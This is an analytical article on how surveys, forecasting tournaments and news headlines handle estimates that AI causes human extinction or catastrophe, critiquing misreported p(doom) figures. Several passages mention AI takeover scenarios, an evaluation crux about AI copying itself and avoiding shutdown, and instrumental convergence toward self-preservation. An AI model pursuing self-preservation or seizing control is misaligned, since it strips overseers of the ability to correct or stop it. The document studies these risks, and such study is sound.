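| 59% gave less than 10% | Most AI researchers put the risk below 10% |
| 68% think good outcomes likelier | Two in three AI researchers expect superhuman AI to turn out well |
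| 55% blame misunderstanding | Most AI researchers think fears about AI come largely from misunderstanding |

All six would need the words "who answered a survey" to be strictly accurate. Gizmodo ran "Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction", and according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines of early January 2024 were all similar. Five percent is the lowest of the available averages, so it is hardly the most sensational choice. But such a headline makes the midpoint of a very wide range of answers sound like a joint finding, and it omits disempowerment, as Harris and Tegmark had.

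Vox focused on the spread of answers and described thousands of AI experts as torn about what they had created. Both sites were covering the same answers, but in Gustafson and Rice's terms, Gizmodo's headline conveys technical uncertainty and Vox's conveys consensus uncertainty. Vox's headline is truer to the data, but readers can't tell from it alone whether the experts were torn between 1% and 5% or between 5% and 50%.

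Some articles also got the statistics wrong. IT Brew (2024) reported an "average estimate of 5%" and IFLScience a "mean prediction" of 5 percent, but the means were about three times as high. A news story headed *Could AI cause human extinction?* said that 58% of the scientists believed there was a 5% chance of extinction or another catastrophe, but 58% gave 5% or more, and many of them gave much more. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* had warned against a different misreading, that "median 5%" means about 5% of researchers expect an extremely bad outcome.

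### Who replies to a survey about the end of the world

Results can change greatly when respondents select themselves. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey that asked the audience at a Harvard University event a version of the broad extinction question. Before the event, the mean answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. Much of the gap probably comes from who chose to attend and answer, though the audience also answered more than two years later, chose from ranges instead of writing a number, and saw slightly different wording.

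AI Impacts tried to avoid overrepresenting people worried about AI. The invitation to its 2023 survey described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and respondents received $50. Of those who started, 95% finished, so few people can have quit over the questions about extinction. Only about 10% said they were particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. According to the FAQ, respondents who had thought little or very little about the subject still had a median of 5%. This is good evidence that the 5% median did not come from a group of strongly worried respondents.

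The evidence is weaker for the 2022 survey, the source of the "half of researchers" claim. In the 2025 journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that only 73% of respondents finished that survey.

None of these checks can show what the 85% who didn't answer the 2023 survey think. One of them was Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who told Scientific American that he read the questions and declined because many took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". If many sceptics did the same, the published figures are too high. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation because she doesn't usually answer strangers who ask her to do more work. She also objected that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

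Some of the known biases lower the estimates rather than raise them. Researchers who had studied as undergraduates in Asia were less likely than others to respond, and those who did gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment.

Critics have also pointed to the funders, which include Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Grace replied that much of the money went to respondents to reduce bias, which a funder seeking a biased result would be unlikely to want. That is a fair answer about who took part, but it doesn't address the complaint that the funders' interests influenced the choice of questions.

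### What the wording does to the answer

Dietterich also objected that respondents had to assume machines will one day outperform people at everything, which not every researcher accepts. This objection applies to the general question, and so to the 38% and the 68%, but not to the three extinction questions, which do not contain that assumption and yet drew higher answers. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. His objection applies to all four questions.

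Grace concedes that nobody can tell from the answers how much of the probability refers to literal extinction. Some respondents mentioned other disasters in their comments, and in her experience AI researchers often worry more about those than about extinction. Any headline that mentions only extinction therefore overstates what respondents said, by an unknown amount.

Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by other researchers that gives more reason for caution about their own results. College graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI nearly a million times lower when the question came with examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. If AI researchers respond similarly, 5% may be little more than a habitual way of writing "small". Grace doubts this because someone who means 0.0001% would more naturally write 0 or 1 than 5, and because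 respondents who had thought a lot about advanced AI gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. The second reason is stronger, since people who have spent time on the subject have probably come across other small risks.

Grace and colleagues also warn that their respondents are experts in AI but have no known skill at forecasting. The answers differ so widely that most of them must be far from the truth. Knowing how today's systems work may not help much with the question either. Sundin compared surveying AI researchers to asking the Wright brothers about the risks of flying in a jumbo jet. In its 2022 questionnaire, AI Impacts asked people to "just give us your current best guesses", but news stories about the results seldom used the word "guess".

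### The case for surveying researchers anyway

Grace defends the surveys on the grounds that they disprove the once common belief that nobody who works on AI takes the danger seriously. She told New Scientist that the precise figure matters much less than the fact that most researchers don't dismiss the risk as tiny. The respondents needn't be good forecasters for this purpose, because the survey is evidence of what researchers think, not of what AI will do.

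The defence holds up even on the very pessimistic assumption that nobody who ignored the 2023 invitation would have given 10% or more. The 38% of respondents who gave such an answer to the general question would still amount to about 1,000 published researchers, or roughly 6% of everyone the invitation reached.

Other surveys have found similar views. In 2022 a different team asked researchers in computational linguistics whether AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, and 36% of 327 respondents agreed. The other 64% disagreed, and respondents could consider such a catastrophe plausible while thinking it very unlikely. A 2023 survey of 216 computer science professors found 72% optimistic about where "we will land with AI in the end" and 17% pessimistic, which fits the mixture of hope and worry in Grace's results.

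Concern about AI catastrophe is common among researchers, though this doesn't make it correct, and superforecasters have given much lower figures. A news story is wrong if it attributes the concern to only a few famous scientists or presents 5% as a measurement of the risk.

### Later surveys

AI Impacts has announced that the results of its 2024 round are coming soon. Newer surveys by others are smaller and use different questions. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 experts about their beliefs and what they had read. Most were academics Field found through NeurIPS papers. The response rate was 10%, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a Cambridge fellowship programme that Field also belonged to.

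Field found that 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both statements. These views are consistent, since a person can think a danger is exaggerated and still want someone to work on it, but readers won't learn that some respondents held both if a reporter quotes only one of the figures.

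Field describes two camps, one of which sees AI as a tool that people can control and the other as an agent that they may not be able to control. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. One such idea is instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different aims would pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as keeping themselves running. Field's detailed results show that 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. (The summary of the paper says that only 21% had heard of it, which cannot be right if the other 37% knew at least a little about it.)

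Field concludes that better communication should start with such concepts. But concern may lead to knowledge instead, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about AI safety than people who think the subject is nonsense. The sample also included only about ten safety researchers, so comparisons between professions are shaky.

In 2026 the University of Queensland and MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published the views of 272 experts on the most urgent AI risks. Axios made a bar chart from some of their estimates of how likely catastrophic harm is between 2025 and 2030 if AI development continues on its current path. Dangerous AI capabilities ranked highest at 21.5%, followed by cyberattacks and weapons at 21%, and false information ranked lowest at 12.8%.

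Axios printed this chart in its September 2026 story under the question "So how would AI kill us all, exactly?" But catastrophic harm can fall far short of extinction. It is hard to believe that the experts saw a one-in-eight chance of false information killing everyone by 2030, so they must have been thinking of smaller disasters as well. A reader who took the bars for odds of extinction would conclude that experts now see a risk of more than 20% within about five years. In 2023, the median researcher gave 5% with no time limit.

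## Superforecasters and AI experts: a disagreement and its press coverage

Researchers who answer surveys about AI know the technology, but nobody has shown that they forecast well. Superforecasters have top records on questions whose answers are now known, usually about politics or economics within a year or two, but there is little evidence that their skill carries over to AI. In 2022 the psychologist Philip Tetlock and others at the Forecasting Research Institute brought both groups together in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, hoping that each would learn from the other.

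### The 2022 tournament

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. She probably swapped the two totals, because the same write-up lists 88 superforecasters who answered the AI questions. Only about 30 of the experts specialised in AI.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses the tournament's forecasts to weigh the dangers of scientific progress and describes how the tournament worked. Participants first submitted forecasts alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next, the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and everyone debated again before giving a new individual forecast.

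Forecasting contests normally reward accuracy, but forecasts about 2100 cannot be checked yet. For dates after 2030, the organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predicted the answers of other superforecasters and experts, and those who predicted these answers most accurately scored highest. The organisers also offered prizes for good explanations. The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, had asked for explanations that would change other people's minds in the right direction.

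The median superforecaster put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Extinction here included a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 2.13% and 12%.

Superforecasters gave the lower figures but did not dismiss the danger. They thought AI about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction by 2100. When the organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to avoid existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

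In their written arguments, sceptics stressed how hard it would be to kill everyone, since millions of people live in remote places and an AI would have little reason to go to the trouble of reaching them. Worried participants answered that an AI might improve itself until it could do so, and that it would need to succeed only once. The point about remote places can help explain why the two groups disagreed about extinction, but not why they disagreed about a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity.

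People with high reciprocal scores, who were good at guessing others' answers, were less worried than the rest. Among the top fifth, the median estimate for extinction was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts, though that group of experts was five people. This would favour the low estimates if people with high scores are also good at predicting what AI will do, but nobody knows whether they are. The superforecasters' advantage on these scores came from predicting one another, which may be easier in a small community whose members often discuss forecasts.

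Such small estimates may also depend on how the question is asked. In an experiment that was part of the Forecasting Research Institute's work with the public, college graduates' estimates fell by a factor of nearly a million when the question was put differently. In a comment under the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an employee expected a weaker effect on the tournament's participants, because the experts already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but the tournament didn't test it.

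### Why so few people changed their minds

In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander wrote that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill were supposed to lead the two groups to agree on good predictions, but that this did not happen. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, although they could earn money by persuading others.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views because they would never be embarrassed by the right answer. They point out that those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and that they overestimated how worried other people were about the long run. The mistake about other people's views is good evidence of bias, but the extreme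 long-range forecasts are weaker evidence, since anyone who expects the danger to arrive in the 2040s would also give ordinary forecasts for 2024. The superforecasters were also no more likely to be embarrassed by the right answer than the people most worried about AI.

Participants who commented on the announcement gave more mundane explanations. One recalled often waiting more than a week for feedback from others and forgetting the details by then. Another had wanted to set up calls because comment threads seemed a poor place to argue about something so complicated. One reader noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so the experts were not a neutral sample of their professions.

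### A second attempt with 22 people

The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and much more contact between them. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. It brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts. Open Philanthropy paid for the project, and its staff and others in effective altruism had recommended the concerned experts. Over eight weeks the participants read background material, wrote to each other and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned expert spent 31.

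The median sceptic initially put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.10%, and ended at 0.12%. The median concerned participant went from 25% to 20%. Many participants said the project's arguments weren't what had changed their estimates. The organisers picked people because they disagreed strongly, so the 25% can't be taken as a typical expert's estimate.

Both groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of their disagreement. The long hours also weaken the idea that the tournament failed because people had not engaged enough. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in a podcast interview that he saw no evidence that even a thousand hours would have brought agreement (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*).

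The participants also searched for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates for 2100 the most. If the two sides expected different things in the next few years, events could show who was right. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer to even one of the best cruxes would on average close only about 1.2 points of the 22.7-percentage-point gap between the median pair.

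One strong crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. According to Karger, the sceptics gave this about a 1% chance and said such a finding would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. Weighted by its 1% chance, that rise of 0.9 percentage points comes to 0.009 points. If the sceptics are consistent, a negative answer has to lower their estimate slightly, to about 0.09%, because 0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × 0.09% brings the average back to 0.1%. They therefore expected their views to be almost unchanged in 2030, although a positive finding would change them substantially.

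Other cruxes mattered mostly to one side. The concerned group paid attention to research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. It would also have revised its forecasts substantially after a war between major powers, perhaps because such a war could set off a race to build AI. Sceptics cared more about new lethal technologies and real cases of AI systems seeking power. Neither AI's near-term economic effects nor progress in many of its abilities was a strong crux, so people who follow the debate through stories about jobs and new models are mostly reading about evidence that neither side expected to settle it.

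The two groups agreed about more than their estimates of the risk by 2100 suggest. Both thought AI would probably outperform humans mentally in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with sceptics giving this a 90% chance and concerned participants 88%. The sceptics put the chance that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

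Much of the disagreement is therefore about timing. The difference matters because a government that expects the danger in 2450 has much less reason to act this decade than one that expects it in 2045. The thousand-year figures also cover outcomes short of extinction, and many participants in both groups said they had no confidence in forecasts of such distant events.

The groups also reasoned differently. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from what happened to large animals on most continents after humans arrived, and was more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. One reader of the results suggested that this was more than a difference in taste, since anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that an argument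 is probably not good enough if it doesn't persuade people chosen for their forecasting record. That reply is strong only if a good forecasting record is evidence of good judgment about AI. By the time Rosenberg and colleagues published the study in the journal Risk Analysis, as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), some of the tournament's own questions had begun to provide a test of this.

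### How the forecasts turned out

Of the 172 questions in the tournament, 38 now have known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the largest surprises were in AI. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual results on three standard tests of language models, and to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.

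| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold level at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. But the same rapid improvement in language models contributed to all four results, so they are not really separate tests.

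The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50. It actually cost $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be capturing from the air, the experts by more. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

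Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have placed at about the 3rd percentile in the tournament. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but not enough to beat the trend rule.

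Participants' short-term accuracy also had close to zero correlation with their estimates of each long-term risk, so the most accurate quarter of participants was not consistently more or less worried than the least accurate. These results do not support a reporter who prefers the superforecasters' 0.38% because of their track record, or the experts' 3% because they did better on AI.

The superforecasters underestimated AI's progress, which may have led them to underestimate its dangers too. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AGI arrives by 2070, defining AGI as any cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or transform the economy as deeply. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median for human extinction by 2100 was 1%, compared with 0.225% for AI-caused extinction without it. The AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. Even when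 assuming AGI, the superforecasters gave a lower median than the experts gave without that assumption. Correcting the superforecasters' timelines would therefore raise their estimates several times over, but most of the disagreement would remain.

More recent forecasts have followed the same pattern. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of progress with predictions by several groups. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, experts less, and only the heads of AI companies tended to expect too much. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Todd, who takes part in one of the institute's panels, also underestimated progress, forecasting in August 2025 that AI would score 32%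 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it scored 94% by September. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

### Newer estimates from people and from AI

That panel is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly asks AI experts, superforecasters and the public new questions. In May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 5% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100. The tournament's AI experts had given 12% for nearly the same question. The two groups of experts are different, and the tournament had recruited heavily from the effective altruism community, so the lower figure doesn't show that experts have become less worried.

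The estimate also depends on how quickly AI improves. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 2% chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and a 10% chance if by then it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work. Superforecasters were more worried than experts about smaller disasters. They gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause at least $100 billion in damage by 2050, while experts gave 62% and the public 35%. Superforecasters are therefore more optimistic than experts mainly about the largest disasters.

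In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute also began publishing forecasts made by AI models. Its Automated AI Risk Outlook takes the median of four leading models from different families. According to *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model searches the web every week, reads sources and gives its probabilities with a short explanation. At launch, the models put the chance that AI causes the deaths of at least 10% of humanity at 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, according to *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

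The AI forecasts were higher overall than those of the human experts, whose median for 2050 was 2%. The models' estimates for that year ranged from 1.5% (Anthropic's Opus 5) to 7.5% (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra), so the answer can differ fivefold depending on the model. In July 2026 a model matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark. This is a reason to take such forecasts seriously on ordinary questions, but a much weaker reason to trust them about catastrophe, just as a good short-term record was little reason to trust the human forecasters on that question. The models were also trained on human writing, including p(doom) estimates, so their agreement or disagreement with humans isn't independent evidence.

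### The gap in the press

The Economist covered the tournament in July 2023 and called superforecasters more optimistic than AI experts, which describes their attitude without implying that either group is right. Vox's article on the adversarial collaboration said that the experts put far higher odds on disaster. Its writer admitted to having no idea how to tell who was right, and so treated neither group as the authority. Neither outlet could report how the forecasts turned out because the institute had not yet scored them.

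How large the disagreement looks depends on whether a writer subtracts one estimate from the other or divides them.

| Estimates by 2100 | Lower | Higher | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, AI kills over 10% of people | 2.13% | 12% | 9.9 | 5.6 |
| Tournament, AI causes extinction | 0.38% | 3% | 2.6 | 7.9 |
| Collaboration, before | 0.10% | 25% | 24.9 | 250 |
| Collaboration, after | 0.12% | 20% | 19.9 | 167 |

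The tournament's groups disagreed more about catastrophe than about extinction if the gap is measured in percentage points, but more about extinction if it is measured as a ratio. Percentage points show how much extra danger the more worried group sees. A ratio better shows that one group thinks the risk is very small and the other doesn't, though it can make the difference between two tiny numbers sound enormous. A story that gives both groups' estimates lets readers calculate either measure.

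In the 2024 interview, Karger described the gap between the sceptics and the concerned group first as a factor of 250 and then as about 25 percentage points. Karger also recalled the tournament's estimates of extinction from AI as 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters, but those were the estimates for extinction from all causes. A journalist quoting the interview would have doubled the experts' figure for AI and nearly tripled the superforecasters'.

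Shendruk's newsletter returned to the tournament in September 2026 and treated no group as an authority. She showed that individual estimates in nearly every group ran from 0% to about 75%, which the comparison of medians had hidden. The range is useful because it shows that many experts and superforecasters disagreed with their own side. But she wrote that expert guesses are no better than the reader's, and her passage on the tournament doesn't mention the resolved questions, on which experts and superforecasters easily beat the public. She may be right about extinction itself, since nobody's accuracy has been tested on that question.

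Harford left out the human groups and reported the AI forecasts, from a project his column calls the Automatic AI Risks Outlook. Unlike most stories about p(doom), his column gave the outcome and the deadline with each figure. It put the chance that AI kills a billion or so people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. The 2050 figure was 6% when the project launched. The forecasts are updated weekly, which may explain the difference, although the column's 8.5% for a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 is the same as at launch. Harford also saw value in the project's forecasts of smaller losses, because people can check them and might learn something about the larger risks.

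In Todd's article, which focuses on the resolved forecasts, the heads of AI companies score best. Those forecasts were about how quickly AI would improve and spread. A reader could therefore assume that the executives' timelines will roughly hold, with some delay, but the scores give no reason to prefer their estimates of catastrophe.

The institute itself made a mistake when it launched the AI forecasts. To show how widely estimates vary, it compared the panel's figures with a 25% chance of human extinction it attributed to Amodei. But Amodei's 25% also covered outcomes short of extinction, and the panel's 2% by 2050 was for an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity.

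## One researcher's estimate in the headlines: September 2026

The estimate that filled headlines in September 2026 came from one person's reply on the social network X. Forecasting tournaments, by contrast, define their questions carefully and collect many answers.

On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that the two companies were racing to build superintelligence and "gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* quotes his thread at length, but the quoted passages contain no probability.

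The number came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and was not resigning. He replied that Coxon was correct and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the company was not clearly on track to have one. In a follow-up, he said that the risk from present models was low but that he was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, which he said was happening faster than the company had expected. In the passages that news outlets quoted, he did not explain how he arrived at 10%.

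The two men gave different deadlines. "By the end of the decade" means around 2030, while "within the next decade", written in September 2026, means by September 2036. Coxon was describing what his colleagues believe, whereas Hubinger was giving his own estimate.

By 10 September, Coxon's post had more than 150 million views, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) had already counted at least ten people who left the biggest AI companies over grave concerns about the technology. But an earlier story in Fortune (2026) noted that most of the criticism from departing researchers had been aimed at OpenAI, and that this time two current Anthropic employees had publicly backed some of what Coxon said. The computer scientist Cal Newport found the replies more shocking than the resignation. The title of his response, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This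 Is Not Okay*, presents a forecast as a threat.

### From the post to the headline

CBS News and Tom's Hardware soon put the estimate in their headlines, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* and *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. The San Francisco site SFist ran Leanne Maxwell's *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (2026), and PinkNews ran *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026). Other headlines gave Coxon's warning without a percentage, including Novara Media's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All Within a Decade'* and Aaron Leong's *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036* (2026) on HotHardware.

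| Headline | Speaker | Verb | Chance | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBS News | Anthropic researcher | says | more than 10% | none |
| Fox Business | Anthropic researcher | says | over 10% | next decade |
| Tom's Hardware | Anthropic safety researcher | says | more than 10% | next 10 years |
| PinkNews | Anthropic researcher | says | more than 10% | next 10 years |
| Maxwell | Anthropic researcher | says | 10% | 10 years |
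| Novara Media | Anthropic researcher | warns | none | a decade |
| Leong | safety researcher who quit | warns | none | by 2036 |

Every headline that gives a percentage attributes it to a researcher with the neutral verb "says". Some of the articles use less neutral wording. Fox Business wrote that Hubinger "conceded" that Coxon was right, which suggests that the claim is true and that Hubinger was reluctant to admit it.

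By saying "over", Hubinger gave a minimum, which is compatible with both 11% and 60%. Maxwell's headline dropped the word and gave a single figure, although her article quotes the original. The PBS NewsHour presenter spoke of a "roughly 10 percent chance", which could be 8%, and apparently credited it to Coxon, according to the transcript on the website of TPT, a public television station. An Axios explainer departed furthest from Hubinger's statement, saying that AI researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity, a phrase that would also cover a one-in-a-billion chance.

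Leong's headline attributes a 2036 deadline to Coxon, which fits Hubinger's reply but not Coxon's own post. It also leaves out the probability, so the date looks like a prediction. Novara Media similarly changed "by the end of the decade" to "within a decade" inside quotation marks. The CBS News headline gave no timeframe, but the description of a CBS News video on the same story includes "within the next decade".

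CBS News, Tom's Hardware and PinkNews also merged two of Hubinger's sentences in their headlines. He wrote that AI "could kill all humans", and in the next sentence that he thought "it" was over 10%. The result was a more than 10% chance that AI "could" kill all humans. Taken literally, that is the chance that AI becomes able to kill everyone, which is less alarming than the chance that it does. Hubinger's "it" was already ambiguous, and most readers probably took the headlines to mean the chance that AI does kill everyone. PinkNews put the merged sentence in quotation marks, though Hubinger never wrote it.

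Maxwell wrote in the opening paragraph that the 10% applied "without proper safeguards". Hubinger's post has no such condition, so his number presumably already allows for whatever safeguards he expects. Such a condition can change an estimate a lot. In 2023 Paul Christiano put the chance that AI systems built by humans take over at 15%, but said it would be more like 50% if nobody tried to prevent it. A reader of SFist could reasonably have concluded that the danger would be well below 10% if companies took precautions, which is more comforting than what Hubinger wrote.

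Tom's Hardware opened its story by saying that Hubinger had "reassured the public" that Anthropic was trying its best. In his post, that statement leads up to the admission that the company has no plan for aligning superintelligence. The subheading called the risk "just slightly less than the Jets' 2026 playoff odds". The joke shows readers that 10% events happen quite often, but bookmakers can base their odds on past seasons, and no comparable record exists for this risk.

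Neither Fox Business nor Maxwell said what the 10% was based on or gave a competing estimate, though lower ones were easy to find. In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel that summer, for example, the median expert gave a 5% chance by 2100 of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. Fox Business did ask Coxon, Hubinger and both companies for comment, and CBS News contacted the UK's AI Security Institute, according to Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'*. On the BBC's Newsnight on 9 September, Geoffrey Hinton, whose own figure was similar, called Hubinger's "not unreasonable" but did not explain where it came from.

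A few outlets were more careful. Open Magazine's *AI could kill us all* said the number needed "an important footnote" because it was Hubinger's personal estimate, not an official one. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* clarified that Coxon considered the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure on it, not fake. He also argued that private companies should not decide alone whether to develop such systems.

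These headlines are not a random sample of the coverage, because a search for the estimate finds headlines that include it more easily than headlines that omit it, such as PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) and Axios's *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). The comparison can show how a number changes between a post and a headline, but not how often this happens or what readers remembered.

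### Christiano's 50% and Amodei's 25%

Hubinger wrote his estimate down, but in earlier cases reporters worked from spoken remarks, which left more room for the meaning to change. On 3 May 2023 the Independent published Anthony Cuthbertson's *ChatGPT creator says there's 50% chance AI ends in 'doom'* (2023). The "creator" in the headline was Christiano, who had led work on aligning language models at OpenAI but left in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. He had told the Bankless podcast that there might be a 50-50 chance of doom shortly after AI reaches human level. The headline leaves out this condition, which appears in the article.

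Fortune covered the same podcast on the same day, in Tristan Bove's *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'* (2023). The 10 to 20% figure was Christiano's estimate of the chance of an AI takeover in which many or most humans die. Bove quoted both this figure and the higher one, while Cuthbertson quoted only the higher one. Someone who saw only the two headlines might have thought two former OpenAI researchers disagreed.

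Christiano had already tried to prevent this confusion. In late April he published a breakdown of his estimates, largely because people had misinterpreted numbers he gave on a podcast. His broadest figure, a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future, had the following components.

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takes over | 22% |
| Most humans die for other reasons, such as a more destructive war | 9% |
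| Humanity ruins its future in some other way | 15% |
| Total | 46% |

Most humans die in about half of the takeover cases, for an overall probability of 11%. Adding the 9% chance that most die for other reasons gives 20%, the top of Bove's range. The Independent's 50% is a fair rounding of the 46% total, but Cuthbertson described it in the second paragraph as a significant chance that the technology would lead to "the destruction of humanity". Most people survive in more than half of the 46%, and more than half of it involves no AI takeover.

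Christiano also asked readers to treat the figures as having half a significant digit, and said he might answer 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. That imprecision would have been hard to convey in a headline. When he joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, the day after Coxon's post, he gave no number. Axios quoted him as expecting that "we will permanently lose control" of superintelligence if we build it without more robust alignment, in which case "most people could die". This statement includes the condition that the 2023 headline lacked, but readers can't tell from it how likely he thinks that condition is.

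Amodei's case is different because the headline was accurate. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) quoted him as giving a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". The article then changed the meaning by saying that he had been asked for his p(doom) and defining this as the probability that AI "destroys humanity". Amodei had said "I really hate that term" before he answered, and his answer was vaguer than the question.

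He also gave a 75% chance that things go "really, really well". The two figures add up to 100%, which leaves no probability for outcomes in between. He was probably dividing the future roughly into good and bad rather than estimating the chance of one defined event.

Other sites interpreted the 25% differently. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* took it to cover threats to social systems and serious misuse of AI as well as existential risks. Windows Central called it a 25% chance of "AI dooming us all". The figure had also changed. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024) gave Amodei's estimate as a 10% to 25% chance that AI could destroy humanity. The 2025 article said he had given 25% in the past, without mentioning the 10%.

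### Lists of famous people's numbers

Journalists often put one person's estimate in context by printing other people's next to it. In April 2024 TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* printed a range from below 0.01%, for Yann LeCun, to 99.999999%, for Roman Yampolskiy. The headline included a joke that readers needn't worry because Elon Musk disagreed. The Axios explainer of September 2026 gave Yampolskiy's figure as 99.99%. His two figures look almost the same, but the first gives humanity a one in 100 million chance of escaping and the second gives it one in 10,000. Nobody could have evidence that distinguishes between them, and in practice both mean "almost certainly".

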